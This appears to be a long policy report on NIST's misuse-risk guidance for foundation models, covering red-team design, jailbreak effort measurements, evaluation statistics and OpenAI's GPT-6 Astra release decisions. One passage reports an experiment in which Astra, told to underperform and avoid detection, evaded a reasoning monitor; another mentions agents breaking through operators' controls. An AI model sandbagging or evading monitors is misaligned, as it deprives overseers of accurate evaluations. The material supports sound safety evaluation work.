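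If a model could help with an attack without its safeguards, the risk depends heavily on how well they work, but otherwise it hardly matters whether they work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that safeguards are often "underdeveloped and brittle" and that few techniques exist for testing them under real-world conditions.

### Setting up the exercise

Practice 4.2 leaves most of the red-teaming design to the developer. The table's right-hand column applies the practice's main recommendations to the invented invoice fraud group.

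| Decision | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A clearly defined task in a realistic setting | Get the model to write emails asking staff at a fictional company to pay a false invoice |
| Measure of success | A performance metric | Number of emails that fraud investigators judge usable, and the hours the team needed |
| Team | People able to succeed, with varied perspectives and no conflicting incentives | Two people experienced in defeating safeguards and a former fraud investigator, all from outside the company |
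| Information | At least as much as an attacker would have | Published accounts of the model's weaknesses, and a description of its filters |
| Access | Every level an attacker might have | A customer account, then one that allows further training |
| Version tested | Without safeguards, with them, and inside a product | The bare model, the public chatbot, and an email assistant built on it |
| Legal protection | As few obstacles as possible | A written promise not to sue the team or close its accounts |

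A biology exercise needs a biologist, because someone who is good at defeating filters may not know whether the laboratory protocol they obtain would work. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to stop testing early. Outside testers have less reason to test the product leniently, but they usually know less about it. The developer can partly make up for this by explaining how the safeguards work, and the U.S. institute advises it to make clear what it has left out.

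Red teams need legal protection because a company's rules may forbid the requests they have to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies voluntarily promise not to take legal action against independent researchers over good-faith research and not to close their accounts. Its most important condition is that companies should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time. NIST's second draft recommends both promises in Practice 6.4 but does not specify who decides what counts as good faith.

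Shielding the red team's accounts from bans makes misuse risk harder to measure, because banning accounts is itself a safeguard. If the developer's monitoring would have banned the team after 20 minutes, a bypass that took seven hours is less alarming than it looks. The developer can leave the monitoring on and record when it would have banned the team, but a real attacker might open another account.

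### Why a proxy task must not be too hard

Practice 4.2 recommends that a proxy task be at least as easy as the real one, because a harder proxy can make misuse look less likely than it is. For example, the developer of the email model might recruit volunteers to handle pretend money, and count an attempt as a success only if the team gets an email out of the model and a volunteer then pays. The volunteers would expect a trick, so they would pay much less often than busy employees would.

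| | Proxy with volunteers | Real fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Team gets a usable email | 50% | 50% |
| Recipient pays | 2% | 10% |
| Success on each attempt | 1% | 5% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 18% | 64% |

The exercise would probably end without a single success, and the developer might attribute that to safeguards that had failed half the time. A criminal group making the same 20 attempts would probably succeed. Counting usable emails would be an easier proxy and would reveal the safeguards' failures within the first few attempts.

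The U.S. institute tells developers to consider how much difficulty safeguards add, as well as how difficult the task itself is. A company may guard biology much more closely than fraud, so a team's failure to extract biological information would be little evidence that the safeguards against fraud work. If a proxy task is so harmless that it triggers no safeguards, the team's success at it shows nothing about them. One solution is to add a harmless topic to the list of things the safeguards should block, and have the team try to get past the safeguards on that topic.

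### How much access the team should have

Under Practice 4.2, the developer looks for the lowest level of access that lets the red team reach its goal. If the team fails with an ordinary account but succeeds when it can fine-tune the model, the developer has a reason not to offer fine-tuning to customers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) names the levels of access. The last column lists who might have each one.

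| Access | What the tester can do | Who else might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Any customer |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Customers with a more permissive interface |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model without copying its weights | Few people besides trusted testers |
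| White-box | Examine and change everything, including the weights | A thief, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, documentation and internal test results | An insider |

Casper and colleagues argue that testers need more than black-box access, even when customers will have nothing else. A tester who can only send requests has to guess which ones might defeat the safeguards from an enormous number of possibilities, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. Access to the model's internals makes the search more efficient and reveals failures that people are unlikely to find by hand. It also lets testers train the model further to learn whether a dangerous ability is missing or only dormant. Attackers who lack this access to a model can still benefit from having it to others, since some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and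 Claude 2 came from work on open models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It considers black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that the results accurately show how the system would behave in practice, with fewer risks than stronger access. It does not settle when an audit needs stronger access.

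If a red team fails to get past the safeguards even with the model's weights, that is much better evidence of safety than a failure with a customer account. But a success with the weights does not show that a customer could do the same. A developer could therefore start by giving the team the most access it safely can, then have the team repeat any successful attack with the access real attackers would have. The U.S. institute cites Casper and colleagues for the related idea of giving a team extra access to make up for a lack of time or skill.

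Giving testers stronger access makes a leak more likely. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run their procedures through a special interface, hosting the testers at the developer's premises, or binding them with confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. They conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

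### When the attacker has more time

A red team may have two weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Besides adding access or people, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests dividing a complex task into pieces. Suppose a model has three independent layers of protection, and the team has a one in five chance of defeating each in the time available. Its chance of defeating all three is

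0.2³ = 0.8%

so the exercise will almost certainly end in failure. If the team can attack each layer with the other two switched off, its chance of defeating at least one is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

The developer is then much more likely to learn of a weakness that a patient attacker would find. A method that defeats one layer may not defeat the whole system, so the team should also check whether it still works with every layer switched on.

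A failed attack is weak evidence that safeguards work unless the developer reports how hard the team tried. As a simple model, suppose the team has the same chance of finding a bypass in every hour of work. If finding one takes m hours on average, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−T/m). This chance is 5% when m is about T/3, so at the usual 95% confidence level, finding nothing rules out only averages shorter than about T/3.

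| Hours of work without success | Shortest average time the result does not rule out | Chance of a bypass in 1,000 hours at that average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 hours | Nearly 100% |
| 40 | 13 hours | Nearly 100% |
| 400 | 134 hours | 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 1,335 hours | 53% |

A red team of five working full time for two weeks would put in 400 hours. Even if they found nothing, the safeguards might be weak enough that attackers who spent a total of 1,000 hours would almost certainly succeed. This assumes that the attackers are as skilled as the red team, and many are not. But if a company says only that its red team failed, without giving the hours, it has ruled out almost no level of weakness in its safeguards.

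The U.S. institute suggests recording how much time the team had, so a reader could make this calculation. When the team succeeds, the time it took is more useful, but the suggested records do not explicitly include it.

### Results measured in expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time its experts took to find a "universal jailbreak" for several systems. This is a way past the safeguards that works across a range of malicious requests. To count, the jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, because vague or wrong answers don't help an attacker much.

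AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required varied greatly. For two leading models released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the second's.

The ratio probably overstates how much stronger the second model's safeguards were. The experts defeated the first model's safeguards by exploiting a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second, they had to develop a new method. If that method became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes, unless the developer had fixed the weakness. Practice 4.2 recommends considering whether the developer will hear of such a method before the public does, and how quickly it could respond.

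Seven hours of work would also deter some attackers more than others. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost about $1,400, which is little to a fraud group that expects to steal $50,000. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, so the safeguards may stop a lone beginner while only slightly delaying an organised group. AISI adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers might be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

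A single figure for a whole model can also mislead. AISI found that the same model took much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other malicious requests, and that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A more capable model is not necessarily better at resisting attack. In data from a public competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. A red team should therefore test each threat profile separately and repeat the tests for each new model.

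In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It defeated the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not defeat those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for those two sets only a lower limit on the cost, since a team with more money or a new idea might still succeed. Attackers can also choose between models, so stronger safeguards on some will not stop an attack if one that costs $300 to defeat is good enough for the job.

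### Models with openly released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. According to the AI Security Institute, users can also cheaply remove the model's trained tendency to refuse, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. The experts got past the safeguards of open models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, though some closed models with weaker safeguards took about as little time as the open ones.

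The answer to the usual question in Practice 4.2, whether an attacker could get past the safeguards, is therefore predictably yes for most open models. For the main threat profiles, the developer should assume that attackers will have all the capabilities measured under Practice 4.1. A red team can still answer some narrower questions.

A red team can find out how well the model works once its safeguards are gone. Removing them might damage the model's other abilities, so the team should repeat the capability tests on the altered version.

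Red-teaming can also measure how hard it is to restore an ability that the developer tried to leave out. Some developers filter dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI reports early evidence that this can work without removing useful abilities, but considers it unclear how effective or precise the method is in practice. A red team could try to train the missing ability into the model and record the expertise, data and money required. Filtering offers little protection if this takes only $500, but if it takes $500,000 and a team of specialists, that could be enough to stop most criminals, although not a state. The team should also check whether attackers could get the same ability more easily from another open model.

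When people use an open model through a company's website, the company can apply filters that users cannot switch off. A red team can test this hosted version as it would a closed model, but the result applies only to people who use the website.

Developers have to red-team the safeguards before release if the results are to affect the decision to release the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests offering a model through a controlled interface before publishing its weights, which gives the developer time to observe how people use it. The red team should have the weights during that period, since attackers will soon have them too.

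Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, even unbreakable safeguards on a closed model would keep a new cyber ability from most attackers for only about half a year. That delay still helps if defenders use it to fix the software attackers would target.

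## Turning uncertain results into a deployment decision

A developer that has tested its model's capabilities and red-teamed the safeguards still has to decide whether to release it. Objective 5 covers that decision. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gives several reasons to doubt the test results on which the decision depends:

- Results may not carry over to the world. For example, a cheap benchmark may suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm.
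- Developers imitate attackers imperfectly. They may lack an attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and some realistic tests would be unethical.
- The methods are immature, especially for testing safeguards under real-world conditions.
- After release, attackers keep learning how to get more out of the model and how to get past its safeguards.

Imperfect imitation and learning after release usually make a model look safer than it is, while the other two problems can mislead in either direction. Repeating the same test solves none of them, because repetition reduces only random error, which varies from run to run, and not systematic error, which shifts every run in the same direction.

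### How much a run of failures rules out

A model that can complete an attack 10% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. If a model fails all n of its independent runs, the highest success rate that remains plausible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing n failures and no successes would be below 5%.

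| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. At that rate, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that 50 attempts would give at most a 10% chance of success, the developer would need about 1,420 failures in a row.

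These figures apply to one task that the evaluator repeats. Most evaluations use many tasks or questions, and chance also affects which ones are included.

### NIST's report on evaluation statistics

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this second source of chance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant to misuse, because an attacker will not ask the benchmark's own questions.

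The difference affects how much an evaluator gains from repeating a test. With n questions and k runs of each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is

√(B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k))

Here B is the variance between questions, which is large if the model scores much higher on some questions than others. W is the variance between runs of the same question, which is large if the model is inconsistent. Suppose two models each score 50% on a 50-question test.

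| Model | Standard error with 1 run per question | With 10 runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the questions and never solves the rest | 7 points | 7 points |
| Solves every question half the time | 7 points | 2 points |

For the consistent model, repeated runs add nothing, and only new questions would make the estimate more precise.

Evaluators commonly average a model's scores and calculate the standard error by dividing the scores' standard deviation by √n, where n is the number of scores. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions, but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized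 accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them all together from the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that the model answers the question correctly. If ability and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, p is 73%. The method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, which lets it estimate generalized accuracy.

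Keller and colleagues tested the statistical model on simulated data and on results from 22 leading AI models on three common benchmarks. When it suited the data, it gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging but with narrower intervals. However, it requires more assumptions about the data. If they are wrong, the narrower intervals give false confidence, although the method offers some ways to check them.

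NIST found that models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but were less consistent from run to run on the logic problems. An attacker gains more from retrying when a model is inconsistent, so tasks with the same average score can carry different risks. NIST also found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. This is further reason to doubt experts' judgement that a test is easier than the real task.

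The report generalises from benchmark results to a wider population of similar questions, but not to real attacks. Even a precise estimate of a model's performance on multiple-choice biology questions therefore doesn't measure how much the model would help someone carry out an attack.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Suppose a model fails all 100 runs of a hacking task because the test computer lacks a program it needs. The upper bound on its success rate is 3%, and after 10,000 failures it would be 0.03%, yet an attacker who installed the program might succeed 30% of the time. A badly chosen task causes the same problem, because extra runs make the estimated success rate on that task more precise but don't make the task a better measure of misuse risk.

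OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an experiment that shows how large a systematic error can be. When OpenAI instructed its models to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop far larger than the standard error of less than two percentage points for a test of that size. When OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed without instructions, though the experiment is not evidence that it does.

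A developer can sometimes work out how large a systematic error could be. For biology tests, OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% and 90%. The expert score, 80%, falls between them. Astra's scores imply that it answered about 38 questions correctly and refused or gave incomplete answers to about 16. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the rest, it would have scored about 86%.

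OpenAI describes the higher score as a conservative upper bound on performance, but the score corrects only for refusals. Better prompts or further training might enable Astra to answer questions it tried and got wrong. OpenAI also regards its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do.

### Residual risk and the choice of release

In Practice 5.2, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to estimate the residual risk of each planned deployment, taking into account how many people would have access and at what level. The same model can therefore have different residual risks in different deployments.

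In the invoice fraud example, suppose the model without safeguards would add 40 successful frauds a year at $50,000 each. If red-teaming suggests that the safeguards would prevent 80% of them, the residual risk is

40 × 0.20 × $50,000 = $400,000 a year

If the developer also let customers fine-tune the model, the safeguards might prevent only 40%. The residual risk would then be $1.2 million, so the developer might release the chatbot and withhold fine-tuning.

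Under Practice 5.3, a developer that cannot adequately manage the risk could add safeguards, take more time to estimate the risk, or offer the model to fewer people. Extra time helps only if the developer uses it to reduce the largest source of error. For example, a company worried about weak elicitation should improve its agent software before paying for another thousand runs.

The institute also suggests looking for release methods that provide real-world evidence without significant misuse risk. This is hard because the customers who are safest to admit are also the least likely to misuse the model. If one customer in 10,000 is malicious, even an unvetted first group of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A trial with no observed misuse would then provide almost no evidence about how criminals might use the model after a general release, though it could still show what skilled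 people can do with it.

A limited release can also give defenders a head start. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find software flaws and write attacks that use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. OpenAI had also sent the maintainers of the Linux operating system 304 critical findings, along with proposed repairs. It planned to extend access over the following weeks to all customers it had approved for advanced security work.

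OpenAI also reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has delayed models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Setting a margin of safety

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk that may arise in practice. The margin should allow for what attackers will learn after release, and it should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. The institute provides no formula for the size of the margin, so developers have to devise their own.

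One approach is to multiply the estimate by a factor for each expected change. Suppose the fraud model's developer will accept up to $1 million a year in added losses. Judging by earlier models, it expects better prompts and software to make the model 1.5 times as useful to criminals within a year. It also expects the safeguards to weaken until they prevent 60% of the frauds instead of 80%, which doubles the share that get through. The adjusted risk is

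$400,000 × 1.5 × 2 = $1.2 million

The original estimate was less than half the limit, but the adjusted one exceeds it. With a combined factor of 3, the developer could release the model only if its original estimate was below about $333,000.

The next table keeps the $1 million limit and varies the factors.

| Case | Factor for uncertainty | Factor for severity | Highest acceptable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
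| Invoice fraud, with good records from earlier models | 3 | 1 | $333,000 |
| Invoice fraud, with a model unlike its predecessors | 6 | 1 | $167,000 |
| Attacks on hospital computers, with the same unfamiliar model | 6 | 5 | $33,000 |

A developer can check its uncertainty factor against what happened after earlier releases. The severity factor is a value judgement about harm that a sum of money does not measure, such as deaths from delayed treatment.

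Cautious assumptions also compound. If two adjustments each have an independent 10% chance of being too small, both will be too small only 1% of the time. A developer that multiplied five worst cases together would withhold almost every model. It would do better to estimate each change realistically and add one explicit allowance for error.

The glossary defines the margin as the gap between the measured risk and the actual risk. A developer does not choose the actual risk, so the margin can affect its decision only if the developer enlarges its estimate by the margin and compares the result with a limit. The second draft sets no limit, and Practice 5.3 suggests that the developer document why it judged the risk to be within its own tolerances. A company with a tolerance of $1.5 million could therefore release the fraud model on the same evidence that led a company with a tolerance of $1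 million to withhold it.

### Should the developer set its own limit?

The best argument against a fixed risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply it. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, made this argument in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (2024), where they objected to letting the first draft's thresholds decide whether a developer should release a model.

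They still recommended capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a model may not pass without adequate protections. Developers can measure abilities more reliably than risks, and could use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds. The institute dropped the risk threshold but only partly adopted this replacement. In its second draft, it advises developers to match protective measures to capabilities, but does not ask them to define the levels.

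There is also no agreed way to choose a number. Schuett and colleagues list four methods: borrowing limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying the public, and studying the risks people already accept. These methods could produce very different limits. A single federal figure might also be too strict for a model with large medical benefits and too loose for one with few. The second draft lets developers vary their risk tolerance with a model's expected benefits.

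One objection is that the company receives the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. A developer that expects large benefits from its own product can use them to justify a higher tolerance. It can also change its rules after seeing the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its risk levels, after its Astra model neared a critical level. OpenAI was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, so it did not appear to be relaxing its standards. But a company following NIST's guidance could use a similar rewrite to relax its own.

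Competition adds pressure to do so, since a company with a strict private limit may lose customers to one with a loose limit. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds on 30 November 2026, partly so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Under the proposal, developers would demonstrate sufficient protections before passing each new level of capability. The proposal concerns keeping very capable AI under human control, but the commercial problem is the same for misuse.

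US agencies still leave the judgement to companies. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two security agencies issued guidance in October 2026 on AI agents that break through their operators' controls. The guidance recommends that organisations carry out a structured risk assessment before training or testing, and start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied.

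Unreliable estimates are a good argument against letting one number decide a release automatically, but a much weaker one against asking each developer to write down, before testing, which results would stop the release. The government would not have to choose a figure, and any later change to the developer's criteria would be visible.

Schuett and colleagues also recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to report which tests it ran and explain why its evidence is sufficient. A safety case can still be one-sided, but an outsider can at least find the weak step in the argument. By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before each new stage of a model's use.

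### OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a developer can act before it is certain. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
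- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had only expert judgement and preliminary results from the previous few days. Anthropic had been similarly cautious with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, the weaker controls would have stayed in place for another 25 days. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously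 unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

Twenty tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but OpenAI mainly needed to know whether Astra could do such work at all. A few verified successes can establish that, while even hundreds of failures would only put an upper limit on the success rate. The rating still required judgement, because the definition does not say how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's detailed examples cover one browser and one operating system, so a less cautious company might have waited for more evidence.

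The decision to release Astra depended on its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's cyber restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, if the attempts were independent and as effective as those in the tests. Filters and account monitoring add protection, so the chance of getting help should be lower. OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Its announcement included no numerical estimate of the remaining risk and no margin of safety.

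OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to biology. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, the level below Critical, because the model exceeded expert-based thresholds on three of four tests. Two of those three tests may be too easy to be informative, and OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. The Critical level covers helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. Astra was below the Critical threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

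OpenAI treated four scores below the threshold as enough to exclude the higher level in biology, whereas in cybersecurity it had acted because it could not exclude that level. Relying on the four scores could be reasonable if each test covers a step an attacker cannot avoid and is no harder than the real work. In the tests, the model has to predict, for example, how changes to a protein affect its function, and OpenAI presents the importance of biological design as a hypothesis. If an expert could design the agent with other software and use Astra for the remaining steps, low scores on these tests would not rule out the danger.

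## Whether developers can carry out these measurements

When OpenAI doubted a published cyber test, it could build a new one and ask experts to work with the model. Many developers that might follow NIST's guidance have fewer staff and less money. Some organisations that commented on the two drafts argued that parts of the guidance relied on methods nobody had yet developed, while others wanted NIST to ask for more.

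### Methods that do not yet exist

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 members, commented on the first draft in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It said that technical guidance and formal standards for meeting the objectives did not exist. It asked NIST to provide technical guidance for each practice or, where none was available, to label the practice "aspirational" and indicate how guidance might develop.

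The label matters even though the document is voluntary. SIIA pointed out that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as Colorado had done in its AI act. Once a recommendation becomes a legal duty, a company can no longer decline it because it lacks the means to carry it out.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, made a similar complaint in September 2024. The first draft listed seven unsolved problems but, in the Alliance's view, recommended practices as if these had been solved. The Alliance wanted NIST to call for research into the missing methods instead. It argued in part that no program code sets out how a model will respond to a given input, because the model learns from data. That is true, but it is also why developers have to test models instead of inspecting their code.

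Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI agreed that the science was in its infancy, but for that reason they wanted developers to measure more. They recommended that developers validate their evaluations, since a model might have memorised a benchmark's answers, and users might fail to benefit from knowledge the model did have. Uplift studies, threat modelling and monitoring after release could help reveal such errors. They also asked NIST to suggest who should estimate risk, whether the estimates should be numerical, and how to combine them.

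In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute kept the practices and added the footnote acknowledging that some objectives may not be fully achievable with current science. It also added the three measurement appendices, which address part of the objection. But the footnote covers all seven objectives together, so a developer cannot tell from it which measurements are feasible now.

Applying SIIA's label to individual measurements, on the evidence available by late 2026, gives a mixed result.

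| Measurement | State of the methods | Aspirational? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on fixed questions or hacking tasks | Developers and governments run such tests routinely | No |
| Effort needed to defeat safeguards | Outside testers have measured it in hours and in dollars | No, though a failed attempt gives only a lower limit |
| Help a model gives to novices in a laboratory | Researchers have run a randomised trial, with a wide range of plausible results | Partly |
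| Improvement in performance after release | Records of earlier models give a rough guide | Mostly |
| Whether a model recognises a test without saying so | Open research problem | Yes |

Labeling individual measurements "aspirational" would be more useful than one general footnote, but a company might treat the word as permission to skip a test, even when an imprecise result would be better than none. NIST could avoid this by describing how precise a result developers can expect from each method.

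### Experts and knowledge of attackers

Developers also need people who understand the misuse in question. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists scarce expertise among the main challenges, and notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded. Some companies may lack both the experts they need and a way to reach them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked NIST to make clear that relevant experts include social scientists. It made this request in its 2025 comment on the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A programmer can test whether a model writes working attack code, but a criminologist may know more about who would use that code and how. CDT gave the example of sexual images made without consent, where a developer needs to know how people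 usually create and share them.

This request would probably make measurement easier as well as broader. Few virologists are willing to test AI models, but many researchers study fraud, online abuse or extremist groups. A fraud investigator might explain in an hour that the invoice fraud group's real difficulty is receiving the money. The developer could then avoid spending weeks testing persuasive writing.

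In cybersecurity, much of the information about attackers is already public. The institute refers developers to published lists of attackers' techniques, models of the stages of an attack, and advisories on particular groups. For chemical and biological misuse, it relies much more on the US government for threat profiles and knowledge of past incidents.

Appendix D doesn't name an agency for developers to approach or set out a procedure for sharing secrets with them. It leaves the question of how public and private risk assessments could fit together to future work. A developer without government contacts can start from the appendix's three non-state actor profiles, published homeland security planning scenarios, and existing rules for assessing dangerous biological research. These sources can help the developer avoid missing a major category of threat, but it cannot learn from them how many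 groups are currently trying to obtain a particular agent.

The institute's successor, CAISI, helps somewhat by running its own evaluations and publishing methods, such as the procedure for finding cheating in test transcripts. Developers can use this work to check scores and compare models, but not to learn what real attackers want or lack.

Government testing could partly fill that gap without revealing secrets. Officials could design a test around classified information and tell the developer only how its model performed. The developer would have a more relevant result but could not check the assumptions behind it. For example, if officials reported that a model gave "limited" help to a certain group, the developer would have to trust their view of what the group could already do.

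Schuett and colleagues also suggested that developers tell the government about a model's estimated misuse risk before release, along with possible measures to reduce it. If a model were about to make hacking much easier, for example, officials could put more resources into cybersecurity. Even a company with no access to secret information could make such a report, since it already has its own test results.

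### Money and time

The cost of measurement varies greatly by method. The table's estimates are based on the scale of work described in earlier sections and on assumed hourly rates for the red team and the novices.

| Work | Calculation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve attempts at the Zero Energy cyber range by GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 × $168 (the median) | $2,000 |
| Twelve biologists attempting one DNA design task | 12 × $200 | $2,400 |
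| Five red-teamers for two weeks | 400 hours × $200 | $80,000 |
| Eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices | 24,000 hours × $20 | $480,000 |

These figures leave out preparation, which can cost far more than the test. The twelve cyber attempts look cheap only because the UK's AI Security Institute had already spent five months building the range. The trial would also need a laboratory, materials and researchers. Even so, a company that can afford to train a leading model can probably afford all four items. Time is the harder constraint, because extra money will not shorten an eight-week trial to two weeks.

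The sums matter more for smaller developers. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrow ones such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought few of these models, if any, posed serious risks. Running a trial of the size in the table for each of the 120 would have required more than 18,000 novices and about $58 million in wages, mostly to study models of little concern.

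The same researchers therefore recommended more extensive practices for developers of the most capable models, and suggested applying them to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of models below that threshold could use a simpler process with fewer and less detailed threat profiles. The researchers also wanted NIST to indicate which practices mattered most, so that developers who could not do everything would know where to start.

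A limit based on computing operations is easy to apply because developers can usually count them. But the researchers acknowledged that it is an imperfect guide to capability. A model trained with slightly less computing power than the limit might be better at biology than one trained with more, and a company can make an existing model more dangerous with a little further training.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft is looser. It allows implementation to vary with the developer's size and resources, and describes the practices as ways to meet the objectives in proportion to the risk. Adjusting for size and adjusting for risk usually lead to the same measures, since small companies seldom build the most capable models. They conflict when a company of ten people modifies a powerful open model for work in virology. The danger to the public does not depend on the company's budget, so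 risk should count for more than size here. A company that cannot afford adequate tests could still limit access or delay the release, as Practice 5.3 suggests.

The second draft also offers ways to save money. Starting with cheap tests and comparing a model with a better-studied one mainly help less advanced developers, which often have the least money. Sharing threat profiles could help all developers. Under Practice 7.2, they share profiles to build common knowledge and save resources, except where the details are too sensitive. Suppose ten companies would each spend 300 hours on a profile of invoice fraud, or 3,000 hours in all. If one company wrote it and each of the ten spent 50 hours adapting it to its own models, the total would be 800 hours. But all ten might then overlook whatever the first company overlooked, so at least one other company should write a profile independently.

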